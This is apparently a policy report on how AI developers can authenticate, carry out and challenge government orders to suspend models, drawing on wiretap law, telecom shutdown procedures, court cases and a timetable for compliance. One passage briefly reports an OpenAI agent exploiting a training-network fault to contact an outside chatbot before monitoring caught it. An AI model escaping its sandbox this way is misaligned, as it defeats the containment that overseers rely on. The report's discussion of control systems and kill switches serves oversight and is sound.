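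An authority that uses a substitute route must afterwards record the transmission in its national system, including the time, sender, recipient, file name and size. The company could ask the authority to confirm that record, but the record need not include a hash, so it could match a certificate that someone had altered without changing its size. The European Commission does require a hash when companies send evidence outside the network. Companies must send anything over 25 megabytes that way, and a chat history with images could easily exceed that limit.

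Even a finished network will sometimes fail. Each country aims to keep its part available 98% of the time, excluding scheduled maintenance, so it can meet the target and still have about 175 hours of breakdowns a year. A cross-border order normally depends on two countries' systems. If both just met the target and failed independently, at least one would be down about 4% of the time. But Bird & Bird found that every member state relied on the same Commission software, JUDEX, so one fault could affect them all at once.

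Shared software also increases what a thief could do with a stolen login. The *User Manual for the Reference Implementation Software Competent Authorities Module* (2026) covers emergency requests sent to several recipients at once. Police may need this when they don't know which company can help, but an impostor could use it to target several companies at once. The manual also covers a separate step for the judge or prosecutor who approves an order, which adds a second check if that person logs in independently and reads the file.

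### A machine-readable warrant

In *Lawful Interception (LI); Interface for warrant information* (2026), the European telecommunications standards body ETSI specifies how a police computer can exchange warrants directly with a communications company's computer. The interface has a record for the legal authorisation and linked records for supporting documents and for the tasks the company must perform.

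Every record has a permanent, unique identifier. A company's system can refuse to create a second record with the same identifier, which blocks the simplest way of reusing an old order. Each record also has a version number, which starts at 1 and rises with every change. If an officer tries to amend version 3 of a warrant when the company already holds version 4, the system rejects the change.

Officials tend to revise orders about AI models, so version numbers would be useful. An authority might suspend a model at noon, exempt hospitals at three and extend the deadline at five. An engineer who received those messages out of order could easily restore the wrong access. ETSI lets the sender omit the version number when amending a record, and the company's system then makes the change without checking the version. A format for AI orders should make the number compulsory.

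ETSI also provides fields for approval details, the period an authorisation covers and a document's signature, and it has a separate procedure for takedown requests. A company can tell the police system which kinds of request it supports. An AI developer could use a similar feature to list the measures it can carry out, such as suspending one account or blocking one country, so that an official would not ask it to sort users in a way it can't.

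Each country sets its own rules for using the interface, so the interface does not settle who may sign an order. It is also worth the cost of building only if requests are frequent. OpenAI might benefit, since it received nearly 800 requests for user data in the first half of 2026. An order to suspend a leading model may come once in several years, so a signed document and a telephone call would be enough.

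### The US procedure for wireless shutdowns

The United States has a procedure for verifying urgent requests to shut off mobile phone networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities cut mobile service in several New York road tunnels, apparently because a phone can set off a bomb. They gave the carriers no warning, which caused confusion. In 2006 the federal government adopted the procedure, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), to make future shutdowns orderly.

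According to the government's public description, a state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides to seek a shutdown. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center for Communications, a federal office. Its staff check that the request is genuine, ask prepared questions to test whether a shutdown is necessary, and then notify the carriers in the area. A similar process restores service.

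The carriers therefore have to recognise only one office, however many state officials may ask for a shutdown. The office also verifies requests to restore service, which is just as important. If a government had suspended an AI model because criminals were using it to attack hospitals, a forged order lifting the suspension could do more harm than a forged order imposing it. However, anyone who deceives a central office deceives every carrier. The carriers should still be able to call the office back and verify its messages.

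Most of SOP 303 is secret. In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's transit agency, cut mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest. BART made the decision itself, but the shutdown drew attention to the federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, requested SOP 303 under the Freedom of Information Act in 2012 and sued when the department withheld nearly all of it.

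The department argued that publication would help criminals learn the verification method, impersonate officials and interfere with a shutdown. A district judge ordered disclosure in November 2013. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in February 2015, because the law allows an agency to withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably endanger someone's life or safety. It sent the case back to the district judge to consider whether any parts could be released. In January 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

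The department's fear was reasonable if the check depends on secret questions, since anyone who learns the answers can pass it. But that is also a reason to choose a different check, such as a digital signature system, which stays secure even if the government publishes everything about it except the secret keys. Officials who want to authenticate AI orders should design a procedure they can publish, including the criteria for an order, so that they need to protect only the keys, duty-desk numbers and similar details. In the SOP 303 case, secrecy about verification also kept the public from learning when the government thought a shutdown was justified.

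### A signature bill for American courts

In July 2021 Senators Ron Wyden, Thom Tillis and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act. Forgers had been pasting judges' signatures onto fake orders, including orders for wiretaps and the removal of web pages. The bill would have required federal, state and tribal courts to put digital signatures on orders for surveillance, the seizure of web domains and the removal of online content. The signatures would have followed standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

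The bill requiring courts to sign orders digitally would have made forged warrants much harder to pass off. But no judge signs an emergency data request, so the bill would not have addressed the frauds against Apple, Meta and Discord. It also would not have covered a minister's letter such as Lutnick's. If only courts had to sign digitally, criminals would have even more reason to imitate police and ministries. A revised bill should cover any official document that requires or asks a company to disclose data or shut off a service. Congress could apply the same rule to new AI powers by stating that an emergency order takes effect only when the developer receives a validly signed copy.

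### Whether to check before acting

A developer may have to choose between obeying an order at once and finishing its checks first. The comparison of *p* × *W* with (1 − *p*) × *D* assumed that a check always exposes a bad order and that the harm from delay is fixed. A more realistic version allows for checks that miss some fakes and for harm that grows the longer the developer waits.

Let *p* be the chance that the order is fake, *q* the share of fakes that the check detects, and *L* the loss from obeying a fake. Let *D* now be the harm from delaying a genuine order by one minute, and *t* the length of the check in minutes. A developer that obeys without checking has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. One that checks first still loses *L* if it misses a fake, and it delays every genuine order, so its expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *D* × *t*. Checking first is therefore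 better when

*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D* × *t*.

Suppose that 2% of such orders are fake, the check detects 95% of fakes, obeying a fake costs $30 million and the check takes 15 minutes. Checking then saves an expected 0.02 × 0.95 × $30 million, or $570,000, per order. If each minute of delay to a genuine order costs *D*, checking also adds an expected cost of 0.98 × 15 × *D*, or 14.7 × *D*. The two amounts are equal when *D* is about $39,000, so the developer should check before it acts if delay costs less than that per minute.

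The break-even point depends heavily on preparation. If the right number is on file and the check takes three minutes, it rises to about $194,000 a minute. It also depends on *p*, the share of orders that are fake, which nobody knows. If only one order in 500 is fake, the break-even point for a 15-minute check falls to about $3,800 a minute.

Above the break-even point, the developer should take a reversible step and keep checking. For a suspension order, that means closing access to the model while someone calls to verify the order. This may be the better choice even when delay costs far less than $39,000 a minute. Suppose the $30 million is the cost of a ten-hour shutdown, or $50,000 a minute, and the developer can restore access as soon as it detects a fake. In most cases of fraud, acting at once would then cause only 15 minutes of unnecessary shutdown. By the same method, suspending first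 is better than waiting once delay costs more than about $970 a minute.

That lower figure assumes that the harm from a false suspension builds steadily and stops when access returns. It would be wrong for a model like Mythos 5 if someone forged the order to deprive network defenders of the model for 15 minutes while breaking into a power company. For that model, a developer should verify the order before suspending access unless the danger it describes is extreme.

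A developer should likewise check before disclosing user data, since it cannot take the data back. It can collect the records while it checks. If someone's life may depend on a faster answer, the developer can disclose only what would help find the person, such as a recent IP address, and hold back the conversations until it has confirmed who is asking. This limits the damage if the order is fake.

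## Receiving an order and carrying it out

American telephone companies have carried out urgent and often secret government orders for decades. Wiretap law divides the work between officials and the company in a way that AI developers could copy. Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), a phone company must build its network so that it can tap a line when the law requires, but the police cannot activate the tap themselves.

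### The wiretap model

Section 1002 of title 47 of the US Code requires a telecommunications carrier to be able to isolate the communications of the person under investigation, deliver them to the police at another location, and protect the privacy of everyone else's communications. The section gives police agencies no authority to dictate the design of the equipment.

Section 1004, reproduced in GovInfo's *Systems security and integrity*, allows a tap on the carrier's premises to be activated only with a court order or other lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*, require staff to have the carrier's own authorisation as well as legal authorisation before they enable a tap. A technician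 therefore cannot enable a tap with only a convincing warrant or only a manager's approval.

Each carrier must also appoint a senior officer to be responsible for all this, and tell the police how to reach that officer or another contact at any hour. The FCC's *SSI Plan Checklist* for carriers filing security plans includes the officer's name, a job description and the round-the-clock contact details. If a carrier discovers that someone has compromised a tap, it must report this to the police agency concerned.

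47 CFR 1.20004 requires telecommunications carriers to keep a record of every interception, authorised or not. The record must include the telephone number or circuit, the starting time, the type of interception, the officer who presented the authorisation, the person who signed it and the employee who oversaw the work. That employee signs the record to certify that it is complete and accurate. A developer could use nearly the same form for a suspension order, replacing the telephone number with the model and version.

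CALEA does not bind AI developers. The FCC's definition of a carrier, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers telephone and mobile companies and services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. Developers could still adopt CALEA's division of work voluntarily, or Congress could write it into an AI statute.

Before authorising a tap, the carrier's employee checks that the order is valid and that the tap matches it, but does not decide whether the suspect deserves surveillance. An AI developer's approval would likewise protect against forgeries and mistakes without giving the developer a veto. A developer that thinks a genuine order is unwise has to take its objection to the authority or to a court.

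### A switch that officials could operate

A government could instead require developers to install a control that an official can operate directly. Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act would not require such a control, because the company would still carry out the order.

The argument for direct control is speed. In June, Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. An official with a switch could have cut off access in seconds. A switch would also work if the developer refused, nobody answered the telephone, or intruders had taken over the developer's systems.

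The comparison with June exaggerates the gain, however, because Anthropic had no agreed procedure with the government. A prepared developer can verify an order and begin restricting access in about 25 minutes, so a direct switch might save 20 minutes.

That saving must be weighed against the danger that someone else will use the switch. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese state, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. The copied information could show a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching.

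Public accounts do not establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so blaming CALEA for the break-in would go too far. But the information the carriers held for the police was among the most valuable material in the networks. The rule that an employee must activate each tap did not protect information the carriers already held.

In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated the interception functions built into Vodafone Greece's equipment and tapped about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. An intruder who gained control of an AI switch could turn off the model that a country's network defenders were using, or restore one that the government had suspended for good reason.

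A rough calculation shows when direct control might still be worthwhile. Suppose the switch saves 20 minutes on each genuine order, one such order comes every three years, and an intruder who seized the switch would cause a $30 million shutdown. If each minute of delay costs $40,000, the switch saves about $270,000 a year on average, so it is worth having only if the yearly chance of misuse is below about 0.9%. If each minute costs $1 million, that threshold rises to 22%. The case for direct control therefore depends on disasters in which each minute of delay does great harm, such as a model actively attacking hospitals.

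If the developer's staff do not respond within, say, 15 minutes, the law could let the authority send the order to the cloud companies that run the model. Those companies' own employees would verify the order and carry it out, so the arrangement would not create permanent access that a thief could find.

### What the developer prepares

The developer needs a duty contact reachable at all hours and an officer with written authority to suspend a model, each with a deputy. In June senior officials dealt directly with Anthropic's chief executive, but a chief executive may be unreachable, and a duty engineer should not have to decide alone whether to switch off the company's main product. The officer's authority should include accepting the lost revenue; otherwise the decision will go back to the chief executive.

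A lawyer then reads the order to find out whether it is binding, which law it cites, what must stop, for whom and by when. In fifteen minutes, the lawyer can notice that the order cites no law, names the wrong company or comes from an agency with no role in the matter, but can't settle whether using a hosted model is an export. If the order is doubtful but not obviously void, the developer can comply and state its objection in the confirmation, so that nobody later mistakes compliance for agreement.

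To find the narrowest action that satisfies the order, engineers need to know how the company's systems sort users. A blog post on the June shutdown, *Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing*, lists what such systems usually record: the account, its access keys, who pays, the region and the customer organisation. A developer can use these categories to list the restrictions it can impose, how long each would take and whom it would affect, and give the list to the relevant ministries in advance.

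The same restrictions have commercial uses. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some businesses already ask AI suppliers for the contractual right to stop a system that misbehaves. Bhargava also expects opposition to the bill because the controls are costly and many existing systems lack them.

The developer should not delete anything when it suspends a model. Engineers should keep the weights, filters and settings as they were when the order arrived, because testers will need the old version to show that a repair works. Request logs may expire automatically. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5, logs from launch day, June 9, would have begun to expire in the second week of July, so evidence about the jailbreak could have been lost if the suspension had lasted slightly longer. The developer should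 preserve the logs that bear on the stated danger and let the rest expire as usual, to limit what a later demand or theft could expose.

Users need to know what has stopped, when and why, and what still works. On June 12 GitHub (2026), which offers Claude in its coding assistant Copilot, updated its launch announcement from three days earlier to say that Fable 5 was suspended throughout Copilot. The update also listed three other Claude models that were still available and linked to Anthropic's statement. If the order is secret, the developer may be able to say only that the model is unavailable.

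The last document is the written confirmation to the authority. It should list each measure with the time it took effect, anything the developer could not do, and the name of the officer responsible.

### Stopping a job and withdrawing a product

OpenAI has published the shortest time for halting a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI included the system in its wider safety statement of November 18, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

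A research job at OpenAI must repeatedly send requests to the company's servers to run the model. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), when someone orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the servers reject its next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of each job's permission and may use it until it expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Because the servers enforce the stop, researchers do not have to build a stop function into their own programs.

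If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. That is a sensible default for experiments with untested models but would be a poor one for a public model that hospitals use, because an attacker could take the model offline by disabling the control system.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time people need to decide. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes how one of OpenAI's agents used a fault in the training network on September 20 to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. Verification and legal review of a government order will also usually take far longer than the technical halt.

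Control Room covers research jobs, which run inside OpenAI. The company runs its public services on separate, more centralised systems, which have their own procedure for taking a model down. To withdraw a public model completely, a developer also has to get every outside seller to stop offering it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced at 9:26 p.m. on June 12 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). That was four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived and 33 minutes before Willison's script failed on Anthropic's own API. Microsoft's platform and GitHub Copilot also had to withdraw the models. Even if a developer speeds up its own response, it can still miss a deadline if one of the companies selling its models has nobody on duty.

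Customers can also send requests to a model without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises them to look for alternative model names, test systems, automatic routing and software that adopts the newest model by default. If the developer refuses every request at the server, these hidden routes only produce errors. They matter more when an order bars only some people, because a permitted company's internal tool may pass along requests from an employee the order bars.

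### A 90-minute timetable

Suppose a developer receives an emailed order at 5:00 p.m. to stop foreign nationals from using one public model by 6:30. The developer has prepared as described above, but it does not know its users' nationalities.

| Minute | Step | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Receipt | The duty contact notes the time, saves the file and alerts the officer, a lawyer, an engineer and the person who deals with cloud sellers |
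| 2–5 | Preservation | The engineer pauses deletion of the relevant logs and saves the current filters and settings |
| 5–12 | **Verification** | The officer checks any signature and calls the authority on the number already on file |
| 12–25 | **Legal review** | The lawyer establishes what the order requires; the engineer lists every product and seller that carries the model; cloud sellers go on standby |
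| 25 | First decision | The officer chooses a partial measure, tells the authority that the company cannot check nationality, and proposes a substitute |
| 25–35 | **Partial shutdown** | Staff and sellers block connections from abroad, accounts with foreign billing addresses and new sign-ups |
| 35–50 | Reply | The authority accepts the substitute or rejects it; meanwhile staff draft notices and prepare a full shutdown |
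| 50 | Second decision | If the authority has rejected the substitute or has not replied, the officer orders a full shutdown |
| 50–70 | Full shutdown | The developer and all sellers refuse requests for the model |
| 70–82 | Testing | Staff try to reach the model through every product, seller and region |
| 82–88 | Confirmation | The officer writes to the authority, and the company publishes its notice to users |
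| 88–90 | Spare | |

The second decision comes at minute 50 because a full shutdown, with testing and confirmation, takes 38 minutes. If the slowest seller needs an hour instead of 20 minutes, the full shutdown must begin by about minute 10, before the officer has finished verifying the order, which leaves no time for a partial measure. Practising with sellers is therefore as valuable as hiring another lawyer, and the developer should run timed drills on a weekend or late in the evening.

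If nobody answers the verification call by minute 12, the lawyer can keep reading while the officer keeps calling. The officer can take a partial measure at minute 25 despite some doubt about the sender, because it is easy to reverse. The choice is harder by minute 50, when a valid signature without a callback would usually justify suspending a widely used model like Fable 5, but not one like Mythos 5, which network defenders depend on.

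When an order takes effect immediately, as the June letter did, the developer should skip most of the waiting. It should still verify the order first, then impose the partial measure at minute 12 while the lawyer reads, and move to a full shutdown as soon as it is clear that nothing less would comply.

A demand by telephone is harder to verify than a written one because there is no text to check. The person who takes the call should ask for the caller's name, the law that requires the action and a written version, then call the agency back. If the caller names no law, the company can treat the demand as a request. It may still choose to act, for instance if its engineers can reproduce a fault the caller describes.

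The timetable applies only to suspension orders. A deadline does not justify releasing user data to someone whose identity the developer has not confirmed.

### How execution goes wrong

Over-compliance means blocking more than the order requires. In June, for example, American citizens lost access under a directive that did not cover them. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself require a general shutdown. Over-compliance is more serious when it persists. A developer should compare the blocked accounts with the order's terms the morning after blocking them, and restore those it can identify as outside the order.

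If the developer misses a reseller, requests through that reseller will still succeed after the shutdown. The developer may see them in its own usage records, but if a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, they may appear only in that company's records. The developer can find a missed reseller sooner by using test accounts with every seller. It should check before it confirms the shutdown to the authority, because a false confirmation could harm the company more than a late one.

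If the developer cannot tell users' nationality, engineers will probably propose a substitute such as the country of the internet connection. This would wrongly cut off an American on holiday in Spain and wrongly allow access to a Spanish citizen in Boston. Collecting passports from everyone would reduce these errors but create a store of identity documents that thieves could steal. The developer would do better to tell the authority before the deadline that the substitute is imperfect and get its answer in writing.

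When an order takes a model offline, customers may not notice that another model has automatically replaced it. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 went offline, running sessions failed and new requests went to the older Opus 4.8. A customer whose software switches models automatically may get worse answers or a different bill without seeing an error message. Replacement keeps services running, but the customer may have tested its software only with the original model. The developer should mark each answer that comes from a substitute model and let customers choose to receive an error instead.

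The authority needs to decide separately what happens to sessions that are already running. An AI agent that loses its model halfway through changing a company's database may leave the database in a worse state than if it had never started. If the danger allows a short delay, the authority could let running jobs continue for ten minutes to save their work, while the developer refuses new ones immediately.

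### Bringing the model back

The developer should verify the order that lifts the suspension as carefully as the one that imposed it before restoring anything. Engineers then load the settings they saved, add any repair the authority required, and test whether the old attack still works. Each seller has to reopen access separately, as the cloud platforms did with Fable 5 in July.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans spend up to half their weekly usage limits on it until July 7. Whatever the company's reason, a temporary cap like this gives engineers a few days to see how a new filter behaves before traffic returns to normal.

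Business customers that switched models during the suspension have to decide whether to switch back. Greenberg Traurig recommends that they keep records of when access stopped and which substitute they used. With those records, a hospital could find and check the summaries the substitute wrote.

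## Review before and after an order takes effect

No judge had approved Lutnick's order when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12, 2026, and no law required a judge to approve it later. Anthropic could have sued, a customer did sue, and members of Congress wrote letters. Lutnick withdrew the order eighteen days after giving it, before any court had ruled.

An order can face five kinds of check. They differ in who starts them and in how much harm has already happened by then.

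| Check | Who starts it | What it can correct | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The issuing authority, since the order has no force without it | An order with no legal basis, or one wider than the danger | Before anyone loses access |
| After-the-fact validation | The issuing authority, since the order lapses without it | The same errors | Within a fixed number of days |
| Appeal by the developer | The developer | Also mistakes of fact that only the developer can see | Days to months |
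| Challenge by users | A customer who can show harm | Harm that the authority and the developer overlooked | Weeks to months, often after the order has ended |
| Legislative oversight | Members of Congress or a parliament | The law and officials' future conduct, rarely the order itself | Months or years |

Approval and validation happen even if the developer does not challenge the order, which matters because a company in Anthropic's position may prefer to bargain with officials rather than sue them.

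### What export law leaves to the courts

A company that objects to a US agency's decision ordinarily sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside decisions that are unlawful, unreasonable or badly explained. But *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts Commerce's export functions from the Act's rules on public rulemaking, agency hearings and court review, with two narrow exceptions. One gives a company a formal hearing before Commerce can fine it. Anthropic could have obtained that hearing only by disobeying the order, which would also have risked criminal prosecution.

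The federal appeals court in Washington still allows a claim that an official acted ultra vires (beyond the powers Congress gave). In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), the court explained how hard such a claim is to win. The Commerce Department had put Changji, a Chinese spinning company, on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. Changji argued that the statute allows listings over threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not over human rights.

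To succeed, a company must show that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, that the company has no other way to raise the point, and that Congress barred review only by implication. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. In Changji's case, the judges deferred further to the agency because the case concerned foreign policy and national security, and Changji lost.

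Under this test, some of the best objections to Lutnick's order become much weaker. The argument that a worldwide ban goes beyond "specific exports" rests on Commerce's own regulation, and Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can count as acting ultra vires. The objection that no interagency process had identified the models as emerging technology is stronger because it rests on the statute. However, the government could cite the catch-all clause that lets the Commerce Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. Changji lost because of that clause. Anthropic could reply that the law prohibits an order that skips a required procedure, but Lutnick would still have had his second legal ground.

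No court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so it is difficult to call an official's answer to that question a plain violation.

The appeals court for the western states has been stricter. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, Judge Nelson held for a two-to-one majority that Congress had made Commerce's export functions in effect unreviewable, because the government had not waived its immunity from suit. Judge Whaley objected that the new rules would escape proper oversight. The states had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the ruling does not directly settle other claims, but a San Francisco company like Anthropic would still do better to sue in Washington, D.C.

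Constitutional claims are the most likely to be heard, since courts hesitate to read a statute as barring them unless Congress says so explicitly. Anthropic had already won such claims against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A bad motive is harder to prove in Lutnick's case because he gave almost no reasons in his letter, whereas Pentagon leaders had announced their anger online. Courts also accept that officials may act before a hearing if the danger is urgent.

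The general trend may favour challengers. Donohue (2026), in the Stanford Law Review, finds that courts are becoming less willing to defer to the government on national security matters. Katsas wrote in 2022, when judges still accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. But the ultra vires test was always harder on challengers than that practice was, and section 4821 remains in force.

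### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In the suit, to which Anthropic was not a party, Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law.

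The Canadian developers helped Legion's case because the order itself barred them from the model. A customer with only American staff would have had a weaker case, because the government could have said that the order did not cover them and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off their access. A customer also cannot know what officials told the developer in private, which makes it hard for the customer to argue about the danger.

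Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes its lawyer's complaint that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that objection. Legion might have been able to continue the case. Courts sometimes rule after the government backs down if it could easily do the same thing again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do so. But Legion had its model back, and a small company has little reason to pay for a precedent that would mainly benefit others.

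Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon show how long a ruling might take. The company filed both on March 9, one in California (TechNet 2026) and one in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26, after 17 days. On April 8, after 30 days, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). It agreed that the case needed a quick final decision, but its published opinion shows that it heard argument on May 19 and gave judgment on September 25, 200 days after Anthropic filed.

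If a suit had been filed the day after Lutnick's letter and had moved at the California court's speed, the first ruling would have come on June 30, the day he lifted the order. Legion would have waited until July 10.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by June 26. They asked what facts supported the order, who had tested the model, and whether other models on the market had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. The letter imposing the restriction gave no test for lifting it, and prompt answers to the last two questions would have given Anthropic one. The members offered to hear classified evidence in private.

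Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a House budget hearing in July, after the models had returned. S&P Global quotes him as saying that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He did not describe the results, although people briefed on the June talks had said that Commerce's own testing found nothing significant.

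Kessler said the letter did not need interagency review, which would have involved the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments review applications for export licences, so Lutnick could cut off every foreign user with less agreement inside the government than he would normally need to restore access for one.

Five senators wrote to Lutnick and other senior officials on August 3, 52 days after the order. The five named in Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) are all Democrats, though the paper calls their letter bipartisan. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, covering the standards for restricting a model, the laws the administration would use, and how a company could challenge a restriction. No public reply to either letter is known.

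Officials do not have to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, but a committee can subpoena documents and testimony. Even with a subpoena, Congress would be investigating an order that ended months earlier. It can do more by changing the law for future orders. Lieu and Obernolte, two of the four House members who wrote in June, introduced their bills in July.

### Judicial approval in Britain

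Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a communications company a secret technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to give investigators access to data. The notice takes effect only if a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, approves it. This requirement for approval by both a minister and a commissioner is known as the double lock. The commissioner reviews whether the minister had lawful and reasonable grounds for finding the notice necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, to decide.

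Early in 2025, according to press reports, the Home Office gave Apple such a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The law prevented Apple from confirming the notice. In February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and it challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the case secret, but in April the tribunal refused and published the parties' names.

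In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the press reported a new notice, limited to British users' data. If these reports are right, a commissioner had approved a notice covering the data of users around the world, and US pressure did more than any judge to narrow it.

The minister must consult the company before giving a notice, but the company has no right to argue its case before the commissioner. A judge who hears only the government's account can spot a missing legal basis or a weak argument, but is less likely to spot that a backdoor for British police would weaken security for customers in Brazil, or that a nationality rule would make a model unavailable to everyone.

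Waiting for approval also works poorly for an order that must take effect within the hour. For urgent interception warrants, Britain lets the minister act first. A commissioner must then decide whether to approve the warrant by the end of the third working day after the minister issues it. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends. Under that rule, an order given on Friday, June 12 would have needed approval by Wednesday, June 17.

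### Foreign-intelligence directives and food recalls

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The secret surveillance court approves the programme's general rules each year, but not each directive. A company that objects can ask the court to change a directive or set it aside. The court assigns a judge within 24 hours, and that judge has five days to reject a frivolous petition. Otherwise, the judge must normally rule within 30 days of receiving the petition. The directive stays in force during the review.

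Those deadlines improve on what Yahoo experienced when it refused directives in 2007 under an earlier law. The court took until April 2008 to order it to comply, and the government threatened fines starting at $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost its appeal that August. Congress's April 2024 renewal of section 702 ran to April 20, 2026, so a company that wants to use this procedure needs to check first how Congress has dealt with the expiry. Directives already in force, and the right to challenge them, can outlast that date.

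Review is faster under American food law. Since 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order a company to stop distributing food that is likely to cause serious illness or death, but it must first give the company a chance to act voluntarily. The FDA must offer the company an informal hearing within two days of the order, and it can require a full recall only after making that offer. It must cancel the order if the grounds are inadequate. Companies usually comply before this point, and the FDA did not issue its first full mandatory recall until April 2018, against a maker of products containing kratom, a plant sold as a herbal remedy, after tests found salmonella.

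A hearing like this can correct a factual mistake, such as the wrong batch number, before it does much damage. It is less useful against a biased decision, because the agency hears the objection to its own order. A laboratory can also show that a packet contains salmonella, whereas in June the two sides mostly agreed on what Fable 5 had done and disagreed about how dangerous it was. Anthropic's best evidence came from running Amazon's tasks on weaker models, and two days might not have been enough time to do that.

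### Appeals under the two House bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives a developer 48 hours to petition the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider an order. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the bill treats the petition as denied. The developer also has 60 days from the order's date to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The developer doesn't have to petition the Secretary first, so a sensible developer would do both at once.

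The petition is quick, but it goes to the official who gave the order, who can defeat it by not acting on it. The bill also sets no deadline for the court. The procurement law behind the Pentagon case provides the same 60-day route to the same court. In that case, Anthropic waited a month for a ruling on a temporary suspension and more than six months for a judgment. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as saying the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", and a first case under a new AI law would too.

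An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. It continues until the Secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside, so delays in court help the government. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

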